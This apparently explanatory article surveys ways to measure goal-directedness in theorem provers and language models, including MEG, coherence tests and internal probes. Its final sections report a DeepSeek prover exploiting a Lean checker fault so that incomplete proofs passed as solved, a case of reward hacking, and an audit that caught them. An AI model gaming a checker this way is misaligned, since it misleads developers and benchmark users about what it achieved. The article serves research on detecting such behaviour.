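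MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by a nonzero constant, or adding any constant to it, does not change the score. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a goal from behavior, lacks this property when the observer simply plugs in a utility function. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utility would improve the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse behaves the same way. MEG avoids this because *β* adjusts to the scale. But the constant can be negative, so a system that reliably does as badly as possible can score as high as one that does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by a sign would fix this, but they keep the simpler version.

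The score is never negative. It is 0 when the system chooses at random, and also for any utility that the system's choices cannot affect. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log *n* over all the choices, when each choice has a single best action and the system always takes it.

Another theorem, on intermediate goals, shows that if a system's choices affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier variable as for the later one. A prover's output affects the user's success only through the checker's verdict, so the prover scores at least as high for the verdict as for the user's success. A high score for the verdict therefore does not show that the prover pursues the verdict for its own sake. The causal procedure tests whether it does by cutting the link between the verdict and the user's success.

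### Experiments in a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square up. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For the unknown-utility score, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior.

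One experiment replaced a fraction of the agent's best moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the known-utility score was 2.4 and the unknown-utility score 26.1. With 50%, they fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% to 0.008 and 0.091. The known-utility score at 10% is surprisingly low, since an optimal agent with a single goal square scored 37.8 in the other experiment. Random moves beside the cliff probably explain this. A competent agent would almost never make them, so a much less competent agent's policy fits best.

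The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal region, and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When many policies do well, success is weaker evidence of a goal, so the known-utility score mostly falls, though it rises slightly at the end. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the known one does. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This couldn't happen if the search were exact and included the true utility function, but the network may miss the best function, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound.

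### Scores for the toy provers

In the toy problem, the goal is an accepted proof, and a random sequence has a chance of *c* = 1/512 of being one. For a prover that succeeds with probability *p*, the formula reduces to:

MEG = *p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*c*) + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*))

The last column of the table gives the average optimization power, which counts 9 bits for each success and nothing for a failure.

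| Prover | Chance of success | MEG (bits) | Expected optimization power (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Searching prover | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Lookup prover | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Succeeds nine times in ten | 0.9 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Random guesser | 0.002 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Always fails | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |

The half-successful prover loses 1 bit because the goal doesn't predict whether it will succeed on a given occasion. When it succeeds, the goal hypothesis assigns its sequence a probability of 1/4, which is 256 times the uniform probability and adds 8 bits. When it fails, the hypothesis assigns its sequence about half the uniform probability, which subtracts 1 bit. The average is 3.5 bits. Optimization power doesn't include this penalty for failures. The goal-directedness score is the same whether the prover spreads its failures evenly or always fails with *aaaaa*,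 because the goal hypothesis assigns every failed sequence the same probability.

The maximum is 10 bits, but even a perfect prover scores 9, because the goal doesn't determine which of the two proofs it will return.

The searching prover and the lookup prover make the same choice, so both score 9 bits. As with average optimization power, only the searching prover keeps that score if the proofs change from problem to problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behavior only in the situations the observer measured, and suggest that computing it under interventions might help separate true goals from spurious ones. It does in the toy problem, where the searching prover still scores 9 bits after the checker switches to two other sequences, while the lookup prover's score falls to 0.003.

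### Clauses, tactics and whole proofs

To score a prover, the observer has to decide what counts as one choice. In the toy problem, the total is 9 bits whether each of the five steps is a choice or the whole sequence is. A proof starts with *b* or *c*, so predicting the first step from the goal is 1 bit better than guessing among four rules. The goal then determines each of the other four steps, which adds 2 bits per step.

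The total changes if each submission to the checker counts as a choice. Suppose the proofs are new for each problem and the goal is to find one in as few submissions as possible. The goal then favors only untried sequences over tried ones. In a run of 451 submissions, the searching prover scores about 170 bits out of a possible 4,510, all for not repeating itself. That is more than the 9 bits it scores when only answers count, but it is under 4% of the maximum instead of 90%.

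For saturation provers, the natural unit to score is the choice of the next clause. In the example about whether 12 is even, E reaches a contradiction on the fourth turn whichever clauses it picks. If the goal is a quick contradiction, no choice serves that goal better than another, so E scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar case, in which a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it walks, so an observer can't distinguish random wandering from pursuing the black hole. On a hard problem with a million unprocessed clauses, each choice could contribute up to 20 bits, but the observer would need to know how close each clause brings the prover to a contradiction.

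Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, faced a similar problem when training a neural network to choose clauses for Vampire. After each successful run, he gave a reward of 1 to the clauses in the proof and 0 to the rest. The network learned to score clauses, and the probability of choosing a clause was proportional to the exponential of its score, as in MacDermott and colleagues' model of an imperfect agent. With the network, Vampire solved 20% more unseen problems within about ten seconds each than with the standard strategy the network had initially learned from. An observer could use these rewards as labels to check whether E's choices favor useful clauses. But the labels come from the one proof the prover found, so a clause that would have led to a different proof counts as useless.

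With AlphaProof, the natural unit is a tactic, but the number of options, *n*, is hard to determine because a tactic is a string of text and no fixed list exists. The observer could count only the tactics the network proposes at each position, but the network would then help set its own baseline. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe an open-source prover of the same type and report that in one run, 32% of positions had fewer options than intended because the network had proposed the same tactic more than once.

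### Accepted, true or short

The score also depends on the goal. If the goal is that the theorem be true, every prover scores 0, because a prover's actions can't change whether a theorem is true. "The proof is valid" is a better goal, but it gives the same score as "the checker accepts the proof" unless the checker makes mistakes.

A prover can score very differently for the goal "short" than for the goal "accepted". Suppose that 8 of 1,024 possible outputs are proofs and one is shorter than the rest. A prover that picks evenly among the eight scores 7 bits for acceptance but only 0.7 for returning the shortest proof. One that always returns the shortest scores 7 bits for acceptance and 10 for returning the shortest. NanoProof's training rewards short proofs, yet Kripner and Straka's software could remove unnecessary tactics from 59% of the multi-tactic proofs in one run. This suggests that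 NanoProof would reach a smaller share of the maximum score for "short" than for "accepted".

A "short" proof can mean more than one thing. Hubert and colleagues explain that when a tactic splits a goal in two, AlphaProof's reward counts only the longer branch. If one tactic splits a proof into two branches of four tactics each, the proof has nine tactics but counts as five. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. They conclude that a score reflects how well a model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system.

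The target variables must also include enough information about the task. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for a system that follows instructions, the instruction should be one of these variables. Suppose the searching prover receives 64 toy theorems equally often and returns a different sequence for each. If the target is only the sequence, the best utility function can only rate these 64 sequences above the others, and the score is 4 bits. If the target is the verdict, which already depends on the theorem, the score is 9 bits.

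But a target can also be too detailed. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score when it is scored against its own outputs, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very informative.

A goal may go undetected if it involves a variable missing from the model. Suppose half of the theorems are about even numbers, and a prover solves all of these and deliberately fails on the others. If the observer records only verdicts, this prover succeeds half the time and scores 3.5 bits. If the observer adds the topic as a target variable, the goal "prove the theorem if it is about even numbers, and otherwise fail" predicts every success and failure, and the score rises to 4.5 bits. Similarly, a model that contained only theorems, proofs and verdicts would not reveal whether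 Numina-Lean-Agent was also trying to save money. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not that the goal is absent.

### Scoring a language-model prover

For a language model that writes a whole proof at once, the simplest approach is to treat each complete text as one choice and acceptance by Lean as the goal. To score the model, the observer then needs its success rate per attempt and the chance that Lean would accept a random text.

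The success rate per attempt is easy to estimate by running the model many times, but published benchmarks often don't report it. Goedel-Prover-V2, for example, solves 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each. A theorem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes, so this figure doesn't show how often the model succeeds on a given theorem. That matters for the score. If, for illustration, one random text in 2<sup>1,000</sup> were a proof, a model that succeeded once in 32 attempts would score about 31 bits, and one that always succeeded would score 1,000.

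The chance that a random text is a proof is much harder to estimate, because sampling random characters won't produce a proof and nobody knows how many variants of each proof Lean accepts. Yet the score depends largely on this chance. If the true figure were one in 2<sup>1,100</sup>, the score of the model that always succeeded would rise by 100 bits even though its behavior hadn't changed.

An observer could use the same model before its training on proofs, instead of random text, as the baseline. If the earlier model succeeded once in 8,192 attempts and the trained one succeeds half the time, the trained model scores 5.5 bits. Both success rates are measurable, but this score is no longer MEG as MacDermott and colleagues define it, and it measures only what the extra training added.

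Scoring each token or tactic separately requires estimating how many ways of finishing a partial proof would succeed. AlphaProof and NanoProof have networks that estimate a related but different quantity, the number of steps remaining. For a tool-using agent, the observer would also have to model how Lean, the library search and any other language models respond to each action. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments, and their experiments used a grid of 40 squares. They also list the need to run other policies in the environment as a limitation. This is a minor problem for provers because anyone can submit other proofs to Lean.

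Even an accurate score would not distinguish a prover that tries hard and often fails from a more capable one that makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of several measures, including MEG, which Everitt had helped to develop. Their alternative compares a system's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

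GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its abilities − random performance)

Two toy provers that each succeed half the time both have a MEG of 3.5 bits, but their GDs differ. The prover that can do no better has a GD of 1, while the one that could always succeed has a GD of about 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by testing it on parts of a task separately. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. In these tests, run in March and April 2025, most models did worse than their results on the separate parts predicted, often because they measured the blocks too few times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

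For Numina-Lean-Agent, the parts could be finding a relevant theorem in the library, repairing a proof after an error, and proving an isolated lemma. If the agent did each of these reliably but often gave up on theorems that required all three, it would have a low GD. The estimate would be less reliable on hard theorems. The main difficulty there may be finding the right lemmas, which a test on lemmas chosen by somebody else would not measure.

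## Coherence tests: whether a prover's choices are consistent

Maximum entropy goal-directedness and the measure that Everitt and colleagues proposed both score a system against a goal. A coherence test can work without a goal because the observer checks only whether the system's choices are consistent with each other. For example, the choices might fit one stable ordering of the options, or stay the same when somebody restates a problem in an equivalent way.

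### Why inconsistent choices are costly

Suppose a traveler would pay $10 to change a booking from Rome to Paris, $10 to change from Paris to Berlin, and $10 to change from Berlin back to Rome. After all three changes, she has her original booking and $30 less. No stable ranking of the three cities fits her choices, and a travel agent could repeat the cycle until she ran out of money.

Decision theorists use cases like this to argue for maximizing expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number and choosing the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarizes the general claim that anyone who departs from the theory follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation.

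A prover has no money to lose, but it can waste computing time. In the toy problem, a prover that submits each sequence twice, in alphabetical order, would find *bdaac* on its 901st submission, while the searching prover finds it on its 451st. If the checker accepted *aaaaa*, both would finish on the first submission, but if the first acceptable sequence came later in the list, the searching prover would finish sooner. Submitting everything twice is therefore a dominated strategy for a system whose goal is to find a proof quickly.

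### Why any behavior fits some goal

The same prover wastes nothing if its goal is to submit each sequence exactly twice. Shah argues that an observer can always find a goal of this kind. Call the full record of what a system has observed and done its *history*, and define a utility function over histories:

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the system would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

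Whatever a deterministic system does, it always gets the maximum utility under some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximizes expected utility for a utility function that ranks its exact twitches above everything else. Even the traveler may be coherent if she enjoys changing her bookings and thinks $30 is a fair price.

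Coherence alone therefore excludes no behavior, so it cannot show that a system is goal-directed in any useful sense. McGregor and colleagues proved that for any deterministic system, there is some environment and goal for which its behavior is uniquely optimal, which leads to much the same conclusion. The coherence theorems describe how a system with preferences can avoid working against them, but they don't specify what the preferences are about.

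The best reply is to restrict the traveler's goals to where she ends up and how much money she has left. Going round in a circle is then a loss, and she fails the test. A practical reason for this restriction is that people often train AI systems by grading results. Such training works against a system that goes round in circles, even if some strange preference over histories would make its behavior consistent. AlphaProof, for example, lost a point for every tactic during training, so using pointless tactics would have reduced its reward. E's developers have put weaker pressure of the same kind on its settings. An AI Impacts essay similarly concludes that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behavior.

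This reply seems right for many trained systems, but it shifts most of the support for the conclusion from the theorems to facts about training. The theorems add only that a system that cares about outcomes should pursue them consistently, so we still need evidence that the system does care about outcomes. A language model also learns habits by imitating text, and those habits need not serve any outcome.

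The observer also needs a rule for which goals to allow. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that a goal should predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Its example compares two tic-tac-toe players, which correspond to the searching and lookup provers. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, a program that searches ahead still plays well, but a table of stored moves does not. The essay excludes goals such as "follow this particular policy", but offers no theory for separating them from genuine ones. The searching prover's supposed goal of returning the alphabetically first proof is a similar borderline case.

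### A prover that alternates between two rules

Economists often use the *weak axiom of revealed preference* to check whether choices are consistent. Under this axiom, a person who picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. Saturation provers seem to break this axiom routinely.

On each turn of the given-clause loop, the prover picks one waiting clause to process. In *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness*, Schulz (2026) describes a strong standard setting for E, the prover he develops. It uses two queues of waiting clauses, one ordered by number of symbols and the other by age. E repeatedly takes ten clauses from the size queue and then one from the age queue. Suda, who works on the prover Vampire, says saturation provers typically alternate between queues in a fixed ratio.

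Suppose that clause A, with 3 symbols, is the smallest clause waiting, and clause B, with 9 symbols, is the oldest. E picks A if the size queue is next and B if the age queue is next. The same clauses are available in both cases, so no single ordering of A and B fits both choices.

According to *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021), small conclusions usually come from small premises, and the empty clause that completes a proof is the smallest of all. Picking small clauses is therefore a sensible greedy strategy. Picking old ones ensures *fairness*, which means that no clause waits forever. A prover needs fairness to be complete, or guaranteed to find a contradiction eventually if there is one, because the contradiction may depend on clause B. If 500 waiting clauses are older than B, E will process B within 5,511 turns. With the size queue alone, B would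 have to wait for every smaller clause, including those that E had not yet derived.

Schulz points out that a size queue can be fair without an age queue if only finitely many different clauses fall below any given size and the prover discards redundant copies. The first condition fails if some symbols add nothing to a clause's size. Suppose a prover ignores the successor symbol when it measures size, and keeps deriving that 0 is even, that the successor of the successor of 0 is even, and so on. All these clauses have the same size, so a larger clause could wait behind them forever.

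Fairness doesn't require inconsistent choices either. A prover could give each clause a single score, such as its number of symbols plus a hundredth of the turn on which the prover derived it, and always pick the clause with the lowest score. If the prover derived B on turn 10 and A on turn 1,000, B would score 9.1 and A would score 13, so the prover would pick B whenever both were waiting. The penalty grows with each turn, so only finitely many new clauses can be picked before B. E's alternation does help it prove theorems, but a consistent rule could also make the search complete. The case for alternation is practical. Schulz chose the ten-to-one setting because it had performed best among similar settings in earlier tests.

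Whether E breaks the axiom depends on what counts as the same option. Once E picks clause A, A is no longer waiting, so E cannot pick B over it later in the same run. The inconsistency appears only if the observer compares different runs or treats all small, recent clauses as one kind of option. It disappears if the observer counts the turn number as part of the option, because "take the oldest clause on every eleventh turn and the smallest on the others" is a stable rule. This is a small instance of Shah's argument, since the turn number is part of the history.

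E wastes effort. *ProofWatch* (2018) notes that most of the clauses selected by the existing rules are of no use for the proof. But most of this waste probably comes from not knowing which clauses will matter, and a perfectly consistent rule that selected clauses by size alone would have the same problem.

### Comparing a policy with random goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a sign of optimization without choosing a goal in advance. They ask whether a policy looks like the result of pursuing some goal or like a random set of choices. To produce policies of the first kind, they assign random rewards to the states of an environment, or to the moves between them, and find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards. For the second kind, they choose an action at random for each state. The score of a policy π is:

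G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random choices)

A score above 1 means that optimizing for random rewards is more likely to produce the policy than choosing a policy at random. In another version, only a few states or moves carry rewards, so doing well requires planning further ahead. Computing these probabilities directly is usually impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate whether a policy came from optimization or random choice. If the two kinds of policy are equally common and the classifier gives a probability *p* that the policy came from optimization, the score is *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

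The first test used 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, followed by how many other states it could reach directly. Optimized policies stayed in the same state less often and could reach more states directly.

A harder test used a taxi game with 500 states and six actions. The classifiers could distinguish policies trained on different kinds of reward. To check what the classifiers were measuring, Xu and Rivera changed about 70 to 80 actions in each of a set of trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. These altered policies should have scored lower by a standard definition of long-term coherence, but their scores stayed about the same. The researchers called their tests in this game inconclusive.

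They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. They trained one version on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens, as a rough equivalent of sparse rewards. A classifier based on the models' internal activity could tell the versions apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of problems. However, it isn't clear that the sparsely trained models pursued any goal more coherently.

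For a prover in Lean, a state would be the set of goals left to prove and an action would be a tactic. A tactic that leaves the goals unchanged is equivalent to standing still. For the comparison, researchers would have to train many provers to reach arbitrary proof states, which would take a lot of compute for a large network. For the prover E, they could reward deriving arbitrary clauses.

The toy problem shows how much the score depends on the environment. A state there is a partial sequence, and each of the four rules leads to a new one. No state repeats, and every unfinished sequence has the same number of continuations. If rewards are random, every complete set of choices is therefore equally likely to be optimal and scores exactly 1, whether or not it leads to a proof. Xu and Rivera found something similar in environments with randomly generated moves, where the optimal policies were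 spread almost evenly over all possible ones. Lean is less symmetrical because some tactics close a goal and others undo earlier work, so the score could be more informative there.

### Using an ability in one task but not in another

Everitt and colleagues found that most models did not fully use their abilities when stacking blocks, and their evidence is a kind of inconsistency in how the models measured the blocks. Each measurement of a block's height had a random error of about 10%, so repeating it was worthwhile. The models measured repeatedly when estimating a block's height was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer measurements when the estimate was a step towards building a tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

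The models ranked similarly across four tasks. These rankings roughly matched the results of a persistence test, in which a block tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. These findings suggest a fairly stable trait, though all the tasks involved blocks and the main ones used at most five.

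But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also have learned to finish promptly and keep its answers short. Taking fewer measurements during a longer task could then be a consistent compromise between two goals. As in Shah's argument, adding a goal removes the inconsistency, although a goal of brevity is much more plausible than a utility function over exact histories.

An experimenter could test persistence in Numina-Lean-Agent by removing a library theorem that a half-finished proof relies on and seeing whether the agent rebuilds the part that used it. The experimenter could also compare how often the agent searches the library when proving a lemma alone and when proving the same lemma as part of a larger theorem.

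The method could easily give misleading results for E. E may prove two lemmas separately and still fail to prove a theorem that needs both, because the extra axioms fill its queues with irrelevant clauses. The method would then give E a low score, as if it weren't using its abilities, although it applies the same rules throughout.

### Consistency with internal beliefs

An action can also look inconsistent because the system has misunderstood its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining tests of behavior with measurements inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text before each move.

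The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. Each change produces an equally difficult problem with the same shortest distance. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This tests coherence by restating the problem, and the model passed, although a small effect could have gone undetected.

The model was less consistent when a grid contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

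They then trained *probes*, small networks that recover information from a model's internal activity. The best probes identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. The researchers used these results to reconstruct the model's apparent map of the grid at each step, and calculated which moves would be best if the map were correct. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were.

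The probe results suggest that the model used the map to choose its moves, but they don't prove it. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, they could change its choices only by intervening in all layers at once. A reconstructed map also gives the observer another way to excuse a bad move, so the method is convincing only if the probe is accurate on grids it wasn't trained on.

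For a language-model prover, the useless key would correspond to an irrelevant lemma with a promising name, and the map to the model's representation of the available hypotheses and library theorems. Probing that representation could help explain why the prover that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran sometimes cited nonexistent results. If the model represented such a result as real, citing it would be a reasonable step based on a false belief. If the model represented it as doubtful, the citation would be harder to reconcile with the goal of finding a proof. Lean can supply the correct list of available hypotheses and theorems for comparison. E needs no probe, because anyone can read its clauses directly from the computer's memory.

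### Restating the theorem

A tester can reword a problem in many ways without changing what has to be proved, for example by renaming the symbols, reordering the axioms, or replacing the theorem with an equivalent statement. A prover whose only goal is to find a proof should succeed on every version or on none.

Swapping the names of rules *b* and *c* in the toy problem turns the two proofs, *bdaac* and *cadba*, into *cdaab* and *badca*. The lookup prover still returns *bdaac*, which is no longer a proof. The searching prover returns *badca* on its 313th submission. This is *cadba* in the original notation, so the renaming has changed which proof it returns. That is consistent with a goal of finding any accepted proof, since such a goal ranks the two equally, but it shows that the prover doesn't prefer *bdaac*, as an observer might have thought.

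Reordering the axioms can have a similar effect on a saturation prover. In the example about whether 12 is even, the prover took the negated conjecture after the two axioms and reached the contradiction through the clause "12 is even". If the negated conjecture comes first and the prover picks clauses by age, it derives "12 is not a multiple of four" before "12 is even", and reaches the contradiction through that clause instead. Both runs take four turns, but on a hard problem a different order could lead to a much longer search. Renaming should matter less, because it changes neither the size nor the age of a clause, but a prover may still use names to break ties.

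Schulz provides some measurements of how much wording can affect E, though his aim was to improve the prover, not to test its coherence. His method gives short names to expressions in the conjecture. For example, *f*(*f*(*a*, *b*), *b*) contains five symbols, but after the prover adds the definitions *f*(*a*, *b*) = *c*<sub>1</sub> and *f*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *b*) = *c*<sub>2</sub>, it can replace the expression with the single symbol *c*<sub>2</sub>. The size queue then favors clauses that contain the expression. New names cannot change whether the conjecture follows from the axioms, so a prover whose choices did not depend on wording would solve the same problems with or without them.

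| Version of the problem given to E | Problems solved out of 19,351 |
|---|---:|
| Original wording | 8,600 |
| Names for only the largest expressions | 8,716 |
| Names for expressions at every level | 9,386 |

E had 60 seconds of processor time for each problem. Naming expressions at every level produced a net gain of 786 solved problems, about 4% of the problems tested. At most 418 problems could have gone from solved to unsolved, because all the strategies in the comparison together solved only 9,804. Part of the gain came from a change in which clauses E picked first. When Schulz changed only the size measure, E solved 9,010 problems. He suspects that the definitions also helped by creating useful new inferences.

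*Superposition as a logical glue* (2011), which describes a prover built into the proof assistant Matita, says that the given-clause algorithm is extremely sensitive to the rule for selecting clauses. Restating a problem could therefore have a large effect on the search if it changes the sizes or ages of clauses.

Tests of language-model provers have to allow for chance. If a model proves a theorem once in 32 attempts on average and gets 32 attempts at each of two wordings, it will fail every attempt at a given wording 36% of the time. It will solve exactly one of the two versions about 46% of the time, even if the wording has no effect. A useful test would compare success rates per attempt over many theorems. The prover E is deterministic with fixed settings, so apart from small variations in timing, any difference between two versions comes from the wording.

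The tester also has to decide what to rename. Changing the variable *n* to *k* should make little difference to a competent model. Renaming every theorem in Lean's library would probably lower a whole-proof model's score sharply, because it writes those names from memory. Numina-Lean-Agent's score would probably fall less, because it could search for the new names. A drop after renaming the library would measure reliance on memory, which limits ability but need not involve inconsistent goals.

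Logical equivalence is too broad a standard for what counts as a restatement. All theorems are equivalent relative to the axioms, because each follows from the axioms alone. A prover that treated all equivalent statements alike would prove the hardest theorem in the library as easily as 0 + *n* = *n*. The test makes sense only for restatements that a simple program can quickly translate back, such as those made by renaming and reordering.

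## What provers do when the proof checker has a fault

When a proof checker works correctly, a prover that pursues genuine proofs behaves the same as one that pursues accepted outputs. If the checker has a fault that lets it accept outputs that aren't proofs, the two can behave differently. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 provided an unplanned test of this in 2025.

### An incomplete proof that passed

DeepSeek also released a smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters. In the first version of their paper, Ren and colleagues reported under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" that the smaller model had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had not. It often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a Lean function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and they suggested that this technique helped it with problems about finite sizes.

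The model came out at the end of April 2025. A day later, in an online discussion among Lean users, Wang Jingting pointed out that both the paper's examples of this technique relied on the tactic `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance. People normally use `apply?` while writing a proof to search the library for theorems that fit the current goal. If no suggestion finishes the goal, Lean fills the gap with `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal, and should warn that the proof is incomplete. Pietro Monticone confirmed that both proofs were incomplete and found a third among DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F.

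Thomas Zhu worked out why no warning had appeared. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, a failed `apply?` could suppress later warnings and errors. If the proof also mentioned a type whose place in Lean's hierarchy of types was undetermined, Lean never added the theorem to its records, so the kernel never checked it, but the build still finished without an error. `Cardinal.toNat` introduces such a type. Zhu showed that two short commands could "prove" `False`, which has no proof. According to Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous model, DeepSeek's checking program relied on Lean's warning messages, so it treated the absence of a warning as success.

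Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, described the problem as a fault in Lean's front end, which reads code and reports errors, not in the kernel. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed it. In a revision of their paper that summer, Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the 7B model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems.

The fault had little effect on the headline scores. Lean users rechecked all 439 published miniF2F solutions and found only one false proof, which was not in the half of the benchmark used for the 88.9% result. George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked DeepSeek's 49 submitted proofs, and all passed. But he also found that two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made them much easier than the original problems. With those statements corrected, the score fell to 47.

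### Habit or accident

It is harder to tell whether training strengthened the use of this fault or the model just happened to produce a few false proofs among many attempts. DeepSeek's training method would certainly have strengthened it, because every accepted output earned the same reward whether or not it was a proof. In an earlier stage of training, accepted outputs also became examples for the next round. As Zhu remarked, the model only had to write `apply?` once to find the trick.

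At least one false proof probably became a training example. The false miniF2F proof was for a problem in the validation half of the benchmark, which Ren and colleagues used in training. Their original results list all 18 problems in what appears to be that problem's category as solved during training, while the revised paper lists 17 as solved.

The 7B model's scores also suggest a habit of producing false proofs. When the models wrote proofs without first reasoning in ordinary language, the 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while the larger model solved 16. The larger model did better on the other four benchmarks in the paper. Reasoning first also improved the 7B model's results on those four benchmarks, but reduced its PutnamBench solutions from 23 to 11. False proofs in the mode without reasoning would explain both PutnamBench exceptions.

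Zhu first thought `Cardinal.toNat` had appeared by coincidence. He changed his mind when he saw that the 7B model used it for no apparent mathematical reason and that it helped trigger the fault. Xin had not seen `apply?` in proofs by the previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which was tested in the same way.

Jason Rute, however, was surprised that the model did not use the trick more, since the trick could have "solved" every problem. The 7B model still failed on 635 of the 658 PutnamBench problems. Leni Aniva, another participant in the Lean users' discussion, suggested that training had not gone on long enough for one kind of answer to replace the others. Most likely, the model found the trick by chance and training then partly reinforced it. To measure the effect of training, DeepSeek would have to compare how often the model wrote such proofs at successive stages.

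### What a later audit found

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested the 7B model again, along with two other provers of similar size. It compared independent attempts with a tree search in which a model proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, rates them, and writes complete proofs based on them. The search favours steps that lead to proofs Lean accepts, but the model never sees Lean's error messages.

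For every output that passed, Vamshi and Yang then used Lean to list the axioms the theorem depended on. Lean treats `sorry` as a special axiom, so the list reveals a hidden placeholder. The table gives the results for the 7B DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Passed at first | Left after the audit | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
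| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts added one solution that passed the audit and four that failed it. Tree search found more of both kinds, but at 128 attempts the share of false solutions was about the same for the two methods (43% and 44%). This fits Vamshi and Yang's view that search could increase the number of false proofs from a model that already uses the trick, but doesn't create the trick. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

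The other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover, produced no false proofs that passed. Their developers also trained them with Lean's verdicts, so this kind of training does not always lead a prover to exploit the checker. Whether it does depends on which faults the checker has and whether the model happens to find them.

Sources disagree about when the fault ended. Lean users found it only in versions up to 4.12.0, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) dates it to versions before 4.20.0. Vamshi and Yang used 4.15.0. Kim Morrison had already found that Lean 4.15.0 recorded the false miniF2F theorem with its placeholder. Vamshi and Yang's first check may therefore have missed the placeholders for a different reason, perhaps because it searched the proof's text for the word `sorry`, which a proof that uses `apply?` need not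 contain.

### Independent checks

Several tools could have checked DeepSeek's proofs more thoroughly, but not all of them would have caught the false ones. The next table shows how they handle the false miniF2F proof in Lean 4.9.0.

| Check | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building the file | Reports errors and warnings | Misses it |
| lean4checker | Runs recorded theorems through the kernel again | Misses it, because Lean never recorded the theorem |
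| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms a theorem depends on | Catches it, because Lean cannot find the theorem |
| SafeVerify | Compares the recorded theorem with the required one and allows only three standard axioms | Catches it |

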